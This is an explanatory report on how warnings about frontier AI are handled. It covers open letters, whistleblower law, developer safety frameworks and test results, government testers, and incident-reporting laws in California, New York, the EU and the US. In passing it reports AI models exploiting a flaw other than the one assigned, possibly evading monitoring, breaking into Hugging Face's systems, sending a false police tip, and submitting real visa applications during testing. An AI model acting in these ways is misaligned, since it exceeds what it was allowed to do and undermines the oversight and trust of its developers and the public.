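In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (O'Callahan, 2026), Robert O'Callahan, a programmer who signed the July letter, responded to accusations of regulatory capture and of hyping products. He wrote that every signer he knew was sincere, and suspected that critics looked for hidden motives partly because it would be disturbing if the signers meant what they said. His testimony is some evidence that the signers he knows are sincere. But a sincere proposal can still favour large companies, and whether it does will depend on rules that nobody has written yet.

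The signers have a better answer on permission than Sacks allowed. Any company may slow down alone, but an agreement among several to slow down together could conflict with antitrust law, which restricts deals between competitors. Geoff Penington of OpenAI mentioned this difficulty when he signed, and only a government can remove it. Sacks could fairly respond that a company convinced of serious danger should stop regardless of what its rivals do.

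Others thought the letter too timid. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained that its opening line, that a better future "is not guaranteed", was a strange way to describe a disagreement over whether the chance of destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%. He argued that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, it would be closed immediately. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz conceded that the letter was softer than the facts warranted, but defended its vagueness because fewer people would have signed a stronger one.

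### What signatures are evidence of

The more a statement leaves open, the more people can sign it, and the less outsiders can learn from each signature about what the signer believes. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% and someone who puts it at 90% could both have signed the July letter without contradicting themselves.

The letter shows that worry about the pace of AI is common among senior people at rival companies, but it shows less about employees in general. One count that Mowshowitz reproduced, based on rough staff numbers from LinkedIn, put the signers at about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. Employees who didn't sign may have disagreed, feared for their jobs or never seen the letter.

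John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, gave another reason for signing, which was to establish "common knowledge". Researchers at competing companies may each suspect that the others are worried, but they cannot rely on it until everyone has said so publicly. A public letter therefore makes coordination easier even if it contains no new evidence of danger.

In an MIT survey, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 types of AI risk each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe before 2030. The survey defined catastrophe broadly, covering losses of $100 billion as well as a million deaths. These estimates are opinions, because there is no past record from which to calculate how often advanced AI causes catastrophes.

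### Petitions that require an answer

A few channels entitle the public to a reply. The British government promises to respond to any petition on Parliament's website that gets 10,000 signatures, and at 100,000 a committee of MPs considers it for debate. Ministers can reject the request, and a debate does not bind them.

Organisers of a European Citizens' Initiative must collect a million signatures from EU citizens within a year, with minimum numbers in at least seven countries. If they succeed, Regulation (EU) 2019/788 requires the European Commission to meet them and, within six months, to state what action it intends to take, if any, and its reasons.

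The organisers of the statements above used neither route. The July letter had too few signers for even the lower British threshold. The superintelligence statement had enough for the higher one, but its signers came from all over the world, and only British citizens and UK residents count. One AI-related campaign used the European route to seek a ban on biometric mass surveillance, such as facial recognition in public places. It closed in 2022 far short of a million signatures.

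### Whistleblower law

In June 2024, thirteen people, 11 of them current or former OpenAI staff, asked AI companies to protect insiders who warn of danger and to allow a "culture of open criticism". OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record (New York Post, 2024). The next month, whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's staff agreements discouraged employees from going to regulators. This complaint went through an official channel, but it concerned their freedom to warn rather than a danger from a particular model.

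California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, gave insiders some of what the 13 had wanted. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, it protects two groups from retaliation:

- Any employee may report a suspected violation of the law, including a developer's failure to report a critical safety incident or a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk.
- A "covered employee", one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, may also report a danger that breaks no law.

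Neither protection covers contractors, whom developers often hire to test models. A covered employee may take a warning to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate.

The threshold is high for a danger that breaks no law. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that there is a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, which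 excludes any cyberattack that a person directs.

A general fear that the industry is heading for disaster would be hard to fit into this definition. So would a complaint that a company's culture is broken, unless the employee could tie it to a specific danger or a breach of the law.

A large developer has stronger duties to respond to an employee's disclosure than the attorney general does. The developer must run an anonymous internal channel, update the employee every month, and brief its board every quarter on disclosures and the responses to them. Staff who take calls on the state's whistleblower hotline must refer them to the appropriate authority for review and possible investigation, but LawAI found no clear mandate for the attorney general to intervene unless someone has broken the law. A company that retaliates faces a fine of up to $10,000 per violation, and the employee can also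 sue for damages.

Reports to the attorney general are not public, so some may have been sent without the public knowing. From 2027, SB 53 requires the attorney general to publish an anonymised yearly summary of the reports from covered employees that the office has reviewed.

European law gives whistleblowers a stronger right to a response. Directive (EU) 2019/1937, which now covers breaches of the AI Act, requires national authorities to acknowledge a report within seven days. They then have three months, or six in justified cases, to tell the whistleblower what they have done or plan to do, and why. But these deadlines bind national authorities, whereas the AI Office enforces the rules for frontier models.

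## Findings that developers and government testers publish

The most detailed warnings about AI often come from the companies that build it. A developer can test a model for months before anyone else sees it, so the first people to learn of a dangerous ability usually work for the company that hopes to sell the model.

### From test result to decision

A safety framework sets thresholds, levels of ability that call for extra precautions. For example, a developer might promise that if a model could help a novice make a known biological weapon, the company will block requests for such help and guard the model's files more closely against theft. Setting the threshold in advance makes it harder for the company to justify skipping the precautions when the model is ready and a rival is about to release its own.

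Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), specialists on the staff assess the models and draft a risk report, which other employees check for weaknesses. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for training and release. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that helps choose the board, only after approving the report. However, the board and the trust must also give their approval if Anthropic is relying heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risks that other companies' models already pose.

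The public learns of a warning last, because a developer normally publishes the system card on the day of release, after deciding what to do about the warning.

When a developer publishes a warning about its own model, it is the first party responsible for acting on that warning, and it has complete power over the model. But most of its duty to respond comes from rules that it wrote and can change.

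### OpenAI and Astra

In August 2026 OpenAI was developing a model called Astra. OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, has two main thresholds, High and Critical. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. No earlier OpenAI model had gone beyond High.

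OpenAI concluded on 6 August that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and announced this the next day. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that the company was pausing internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. The company had already stopped some training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, an incident that did not involve Astra.

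OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can exploit known software flaws. OpenAI suspected the score was inflated because Astra had seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then exploited a different one from memory.

The better evidence came from experiments in which experts gave Astra a goal and standard tools, then supervised without offering ideas. Astra built a working attack on a widely used browser in 29 hours. The experts found that this copy lacked some of the browser's normal protections, so they asked Astra to try the official release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. Astra also gained full control of a hardened operating system in less than 12 hours.

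Irregular, an outside security company, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges based on real software and hardware, while OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. But Astra never succeeded against a fully hardened target. OpenAI still designated Astra as Critical, which was the cautious reading given what its own experts had seen.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced Astra's Critical designation on 1 September, and the company released the model two days later. The framework allows the release of a Critical model if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI judged that Astra's did. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also added monitoring that could stop unauthorised actions and initially limited advanced cybersecurity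 work to a small group of testers.

The system card also warned that models like Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitoring. On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI expanded its account of the tests' limitations, adding that seeing no failures in its tests of Astra's behaviour did not establish that the model was reliable in other settings.

OpenAI's biology thresholds are easier to check because they have numbers attached. The table lists the company's four tests for the High level, at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat.

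| What the test covers | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct | OpenAI's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Correcting errors in published lab protocols | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Hands-on knowledge | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Correcting errors in unpublished lab protocols | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

OpenAI counts refusals as correct because its safety training teaches a model to decline questions it may be able to answer. On that basis, Astra passed three of the four thresholds, so OpenAI treated it as High and kept the matching safeguards. It passed none of the four tests for Critical. OpenAI is considering retiring two of the three tests that Astra passed, because models may now score too well for the tests to distinguish between them.

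OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's training and release for several weeks, and must have lost something by doing so. It also set the threshold, ran most of the tests, designed the safeguards and decided they were good enough.

### Anthropic's August risk report

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering all its public models and some that it uses only internally. In its April *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the company judged the risk from misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developer did not intend, to be "very low" for its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, though higher than for earlier models. In August it raised its general estimate for high-stakes situations to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had no plans to release an internal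 model that appeared more powerful than Mythos. The company was not slowing development in general.

Another of Anthropic's thresholds concerns the automation of AI research, which could make every other risk arrive sooner. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from July, gives two ways to cross it:

- Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five.
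- AI progress doubles in speed, and automated research is plausibly a substantial cause.

Doubling here means making two years of normal progress in one. If larger computers and better methods normally make training nine times more effective in a year, the doubled rate would make it about 81 times more effective (nine times nine).

The August report concluded that Anthropic's models had not crossed this threshold, but with less confidence than before, according to a news report carried by Webull. It also disclosed that in at least 2.7% of training episodes for two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the model's written reasoning had mistakenly been included in the calculation of its reward. Developers read that reasoning to check what a model is doing, and rewarding a model for its reasoning can make the reasoning less reliable for this purpose. Anthropic introduced controls intended to cut the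 share of affected episodes below 0.1%.

Anthropic judged that, overall, the benefits of its current models outweighed the risks. Its policy requires it to explain such a judgment, but a rise in risk from "very low" to "low" has no automatic consequence. Readers can see that the risk rose and why, but not how much higher it would have to go before Anthropic stopped.

Outside review also helps check whether a developer's reasoning holds up. METR (2026) examined the part about automated research in Anthropic's February report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version. An external reviewer can publish its disagreements and recommend ways to reduce the risk, but Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer still make the decision.

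### Why Anthropic gave up its promise to pause

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced this commitment with two lists. One describes what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors. The other describes more demanding measures that it thinks the whole industry should adopt but that it "cannot commit to following" alone.

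Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons:

- **The tests are ambiguous.** Its models pass most of the quick biological tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them does not show that the risk is high. A long laboratory trial can take until more powerful models have appeared.
- **Governments have moved slowly.** Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade them to act, but policy shifted toward competitiveness and growth.
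- **One company may be unable to meet the highest standards.** A RAND report described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible", and likely to require help from national security agencies.

The argument about competition is that if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the careful ones lose the chance to do safety research on the best models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

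The ambiguity argument is a weaker reason to drop the pause than the other two. When Anthropic was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, it applied the safeguards anyway, and it could have kept doing so. Its complaint was that its own uncertainty gave other companies and governments little reason to act.

Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two cases. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will hold its own back until it has a strong argument for safety. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and Anthropic's are worse. Neither promise applies in a close race with at least one careless rival, which is the situation Anthropic says it wants to prepare for. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, as it always was, but this does not oblige it to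 pause.

The thresholds have also changed. Anthropic issued four further versions of the policy between February and July. In February, the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons covered models that could "significantly help" moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Since a May revision, logged on Anthropic's policy page (2026), the threshold has covered only models that could substitute for the rare specialists such teams would otherwise need to recruit. Anthropic later judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 fell short of the revised threshold, "with some uncertainty". The new threshold looks harder to meet, because a model could significantly help a team without replacing a specialist, but it may also describe the danger more accurately.

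Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects developers to change or get around a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He also expects them to treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed a threshold even if it is technically within the limit. He would prefer them to honour thresholds even when crossing one seems not to matter. That rule is better for outsiders, who can check whether a company kept to a written limit but have to take its word about which dangers are real.

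### What other developers have promised

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. Some had made their pledges depend on what competitors do. The institute is a campaign group that was behind the 2023 letter on pausing AI, so it is not neutral on the subject, but a panel of seven outside experts did the grading. Overall marks ranged from C+ for Anthropic to F for xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, with OpenAI and Google DeepMind at C.

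The index's findings on who decides about releases are more useful than its grades. It recommends that OpenAI stop its leaders from overriding its internal Safety Advisory Group. It was unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of the executives. xAI had no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai had no published safety framework, so outsiders had no promise to hold them to.

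The panel considered evidence only up to 3 June, so it could not consider OpenAI's pauses in the summer. The pauses show that a developer may stop some work even without a firm pledge to do so. OpenAI resumed when it was satisfied with its own precautions.

### Who else must read the results

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, turns some of these voluntary publications into legal duties. The main ones fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. Such a developer must:

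- publish a safety framework, follow it, review it every year, and publish its reasons within 30 days of a material change;
- publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, including a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks and of any part outside evaluators played;
- send Cal OES summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models *internally*, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses.

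The summaries matter because a developer may use a powerful model for its own research long before releasing it, or may never release it at all. They are also the hardest documents for outsiders to learn from, because they are confidential and exempt from California's public records law. SB 53 expressly requires Cal OES to review the incident reports that developers send it, but does not expressly require it to review the summaries. Cal OES also cannot order a developer to change how it uses a model.

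The attorney general can sue a developer that fails to publish or send a required document, makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or breaks its own framework. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company that the main duties cover.

A developer can comply with its duty to disclose by publishing an alarming result and then releasing the model, because SB 53 does not set a level of danger at which the developer must stop. If a developer promises in its framework to pause, the attorney general can enforce the promise, but if it promises only to weigh risks against benefits, there may be nothing to enforce. This gives companies a reason to promise less. Anthropic's February change to its Responsible Scaling Policy came less than two months after the law took effect, although the company did not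 give the law as a reason. That policy may not be the relevant document, because Anthropic addresses its legal obligations in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework.

The EU has gone further by giving an outside body, the AI Office, both the developer's risk report and the power to use it. Developers can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. For each model with systemic risk, the code requires a model report that describes the risks and safeguards and explains why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable. The AI Office must normally receive the report by the time the model goes on the EU market, but the public may see only a summary.

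The developer still chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk and does not need approval before release. But the AI Office can demand more information, evaluate the model and, if necessary, require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The code does not oblige the office to answer a model report or to say why it has taken no action.

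### UK AISI's findings

UK AISI tests models from several developers, who give it access by agreement. Its results are useful partly because the developer does not write them. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) says that its testers found ways around the safeguards of every system they examined, although some newer safeguards took much longer to defeat. UK AISI also warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

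A developer that receives such a finding will often want to fix the problem, since weak safeguards are also a flaw in its product. It has no legal duty to do so, or to tell UK AISI why it has not. The FAA, by contrast, must at least reply to the NTSB. UK AISI can publish its findings and brief ministers. But it must stay on good enough terms with developers to test their next models, which may make it reluctant to embarrass them.

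### Claude Mythos Preview

In 2026, one developer's warning prompted a government to act within weeks. On 7 April, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) introduced Claude Mythos Preview as the company's most capable model so far. The card's cybersecurity chapter (summarised in *Section 3*) reported that Mythos could find previously unknown flaws in software and build working attacks on them with little human direction. Mythos scored so highly on nearly all existing cybersecurity tests that they could no longer measure its ability.

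Anthropic gave vetted partners access to Mythos through a programme called Project Glasswing instead of releasing the model to the public. It wanted defenders to find flaws before attackers obtained something similar. According to Tom's Hardware, the model identified thousands of unknown flaws across major operating systems and web browsers.

The White House responded first, although no law required it to. In late April, its officials briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans for overseeing new models. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported in early May that the options included a formal government review of every new model before release. Some officials wanted the government to have first access to new models but no power to block their release. The White House was also drafting guidance to let agencies use Anthropic's new models despite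 an earlier designation that impeded their use.

The plans became weaker before Trump signed them. An early draft would have made the process mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware. By 20 May, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) was describing a voluntary framework for telling the government about new releases. Trump abruptly called off a signing on 21 May, according to Binary Breakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026). He signed a revised order on 2 June, eight weeks after the system card appeared.

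The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, involves the departments of War, Treasury, Homeland Security and Commerce. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* reports that it calls for a classified process to measure models' cyber abilities and decide which are "covered frontier models". Officials had until 1 August to design a framework that lets developers give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* adds that developers may also ask whether a model is covered and help choose the partners.

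Trump acted under his authority over federal agencies. A president can instruct departments to build a testing process, but generally needs a statute to compel private companies to take part. Biden's 2023 order used the Defense Production Act, a law on national security production, to require developers to report their safety tests, but Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. Trump's new order "expressly disclaims" any intention to create mandatory licensing or preclearance, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

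Mythos probably deserves credit for much of this. Tom's Hardware considered the connection clear, and the timing supports it, though officials were also worried about other increasingly powerful models. It helped that the warning concerned a specific, existing model and flaws in software that governments and banks use every day. Officials could also respond by finding and fixing flaws, without having to agree on whether to slow AI development.

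The European Commission had to negotiate with Anthropic for access to Mythos. It confirmed an agreement on 1 June, the day before Trump signed his order, according to PPC Land. Its full enforcement powers over developers did not begin until August.

Anthropic provided the most immediate protection by withholding the model, which no official had ordered it to do. Another developer with an equally capable model could have sold it to anyone in April, and still could under the June order. The order sets agencies a deadline for setting up the tests, but if a test finds a serious danger, the agencies have no duty to act on it and no new power to stop the release.

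## Incident reports and what the law asks of those who receive them

An incident report describes something a model has already done or nearly done, while a test result suggests what a model might do. California and the EU require developers to send some incident reports to a particular office, and New York will do the same from January 2027.

The number of reports those offices receive depends on what counts as an incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus on a definition as of July 2025. The paper's own working definition covers events that caused real-world harm and near misses that could have, but legislators have mostly chosen much narrower definitions.

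### California

Any company that has trained a frontier model, or started to, must report its critical safety incidents to Cal OES. Unlike SB 53's main publication duties, this one has no revenue threshold. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how it behaves), or alters or steals them, and this "results in death or bodily injury".
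2. There is "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
3. There is "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury".
4. A model "uses deceptive techniques" to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

The first and third require an injury or a death. The second presumably requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, which is SB 53's threshold for a catastrophic risk. An agent that broke into another company's servers and caused $20 million of damage without hurting anyone would fit none of the three.

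Only the fourth kind can apply before any harm has occurred. It covers deception only "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", because developers set up tests that tempt models to deceive them, and reporting every deception that results would be pointless. If a model deceives its developer during a test of something else, such as hacking ability, the developer may still have to report it. But the deception must also show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and the developer judges this first. California officials said that the Hugging Face breach did not meet the reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief by Zaheed Kara.

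A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which may be the police rather than Cal OES. Both limits run from discovery, so a developer does not miss them by being slow to notice an incident, and the delay can be long. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, which the company did not detect until late September.

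The report can be brief. The statute requires the reporting form to cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. These required items do not include the cause or the remedy. A developer that learns more after filing may amend its report but does not have to.

Cal OES must review every report from a developer. Members of the public can report through the same channel, but Cal OES does not have to review their reports. It may pass critical safety incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first "strongly" consider the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security.

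Apart from reviewing reports, Cal OES has only administrative duties. It must run the reporting channels, restrict access to reports about internal use, and write a yearly summary. The statute does not require it to investigate an incident, answer the developer, recommend a remedy or warn others who may be in danger. It also has no power to order a fix. Cal OES could therefore comply fully by reviewing an alarming report without acting on it.

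The attorney general can sue a developer for failing to report an incident, or for breaching SB 53's other duties, only if the developer's revenue exceeds $500 million. A smaller company with a frontier model must also report incidents but faces no fine under SB 53 if it doesn't.

The public is unlikely to find out whether Cal OES acts. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law because the legislature found that publishing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Instead, the public gets the anonymised, aggregated yearly summary that goes to the legislature and the governor. The first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in its register of agency reports.

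That summary may contain little. It covers only critical safety incidents that Cal OES has reviewed, and it must omit anything that would compromise trade secrets or security. So few companies train frontier models that even an anonymised account might identify one of them. If no incident has met the definition, there may be almost nothing to summarise, even if 2026 was eventful.

From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It does not have to do so for the definition of a critical safety incident.

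### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Reports will go to a new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust (DIGIT), part of the state's Department of Financial Services. DIGIT opened its online portal for developers on 10 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026).

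New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, the bill that rewrote the act, defines a critical safety incident with the same four parts as California's law, including the exclusion for evaluations. The main difference is the reporting deadline. New York State Legislature's *§ 1422. Reporting* (2026) gives a developer 72 hours from deciding that an incident has occurred, or from learning enough to form a "reasonable belief" that one has. The second trigger stops a company from delaying its report until an internal inquiry is over. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger is the same as in California.

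DIGIT must review developers' reports, may share them with other government bodies, and must *consider* sending them to the attorney general. California has no equivalent of this last duty. The duty is a small step towards making someone responsible for acting on reports, since somebody at DIGIT has to consider whether an incident needs enforcement, but the office can decide that it does not without telling anyone why.

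The attorney general, Letitia James, announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Only large developers face penalties, which can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. They must also share the cost of running the scheme, which gives DIGIT some protection from the underfunding that new offices with many duties often face.

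New York also keeps the reports secret, and its yearly accounts do not start until January 2028. Unlike California's, they may include recommended changes to the law.

Both states let developers report under a federal regime instead of the state's own if the state office has designated the federal regime as equivalent or stricter. California does not require that the state also receive the federal reports, so Cal OES could stop receiving reports from a developer that reports federally. New York requires the developer to send DIGIT a copy of its federal report at the same time.

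Illinois has also passed a law, SB 315, which starts in 2027 according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Three states could then hold confidential reports about the same few companies. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that the states exchange safety reports over a secure platform that financial regulators already use.

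California and New York require reports only about models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that this is the wrong test for agents, whose danger depends more on how much autonomy they have, where people use them and which tools they can reach. They note that in June 2026 researchers at the University of Toronto demonstrated that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. If such a worm got loose and its model fell below the computing threshold, neither law would require anyone to report it. The developer might not even know about it, because a company cannot monitor how people use a model they have downloaded. Matias and Zhang therefore want reporting to cover the whole supply chain.

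### The European Union

The EU's AI Act obliges developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures. Where appropriate, they must also tell national authorities. Article 3 of the Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" any of the following:

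- a death, or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

This is much broader than California's definition. It includes indirect harm and has no billion-dollar threshold, so the imaginary break-in that caused $20 million of damage would probably qualify. But harm must still have occurred, so near misses are excluded.

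The EU's code of practice replaces "undue delay" with specific deadlines, which run from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved in an incident.

| Type of incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
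| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

A developer must then send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. These reports are more useful to a regulator than California's single short statement because the AI Office can follow how the company responds.

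The AI Office can also do more with a report than either state office. It can demand information, evaluate models, have them restricted or recalled, and impose fines, and these powers have been in full force since 2 August 2026. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit using these powers had 36 staff.

Thirty-six people is a small team to oversee the most capable models of every developer that sells in Europe, especially since the AI Office also receives developers' model reports and alerts from the scientific panel. The office's capacity may limit its work more than the law does.

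The Act sets no deadline for the AI Office to assess a developer's incident report about one of the most powerful models, and does not expressly require the Office to act or explain why it has not. The Office has strong powers but can decide for itself whether to use them. The Act is stricter about high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. When a national authority receives a report of a serious incident involving one of these systems, Article 73 requires it to take appropriate measures within seven days.

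### The US federal government

No federal law requires AI developers in general to disclose dangerous behaviour by their models if it has not yet caused concrete harm. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, describe several laws that cover part of the ground:

- A company whose shares trade publicly must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors.
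- All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal data.
- The Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that misrepresents how safe its products are, including by concealing known dangers.

An alarming discovery in a laboratory test may trigger none of these rules. The investor rule would apply to Anthropic after its planned share sale, but it covers only incidents that matter to shareholders, and a frightening near miss that costs nothing may not matter to them.

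Even ordinary cyberattacks lack a general federal reporting rule. In 2022 Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, which will require operators of critical infrastructure to report major attacks. Its detailed rule was still awaiting White House review in November 2026, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). A similar law for AI could be just as slow to take effect.

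The accord that President Trump and company leaders signed in September 2026 does not legally require anyone to act on incident reports. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reports that the accord is one page long, with no penalties or timeline, and that Microsoft and Amazon attended the signing but declined to join. The task force has "no statutory authority, no budget and no place in government" and answers to Trump and his chief of staff.

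Its leaders nonetheless told developers in October to disclose incidents immediately, and warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action". They did so after Anthropic disclosed that a model had submitted real visa applications during testing. A company that ignores these demands breaks no law. It may still be wise to comply, because one of the four leaders chairs the Federal Trade Commission and another is a senior Pentagon official, and those jobs give them powers or contracts they could use.

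The Super Intelligence Force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official, is to build a system for developers to give early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and other problems. The meeting discussed no new laws or rules, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The system will give developers somewhere to send reports, but whether anyone must assess them or reply will depend on a design that Michael has not yet published.

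Congress could create firmer duties. By September members had introduced a bill to make companies report dangerous behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight. Senators were also considering a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could seek evidence that a company was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The duty of care concerns responsibility for harm more than reporting, but it would make it harder for a company to ignore a report from its own staff.

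### Voluntary federal practices

The day after the task force's first meeting, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents. Their document uses the term "super intelligence", or SI, throughout because a September executive order required agencies to stop using "artificial intelligence".

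NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a "control incident" as significant "uninstructed" behaviour by an agent that breaches its operator's limits on the task or undermines measures meant to keep humans in charge. Behaviour is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. An agent getting around a restriction on its own initiative therefore counts, even if nobody outside the company is affected. When a criminal tricks an agent with instructions hidden in a web page, the result is not mainly a control incident.

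The same document defines a near miss as an event that stopped short of a control incident but presented a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one. The agencies want companies to set criteria for recognising both kinds of event, keep the evidence and be able to shut an agent down quickly. They also want companies to notify the government, share information publicly and set up ways for outsiders to report problems to the company. According to Hoefer, the document creates channels for reporting incidents and near misses to all three agencies.

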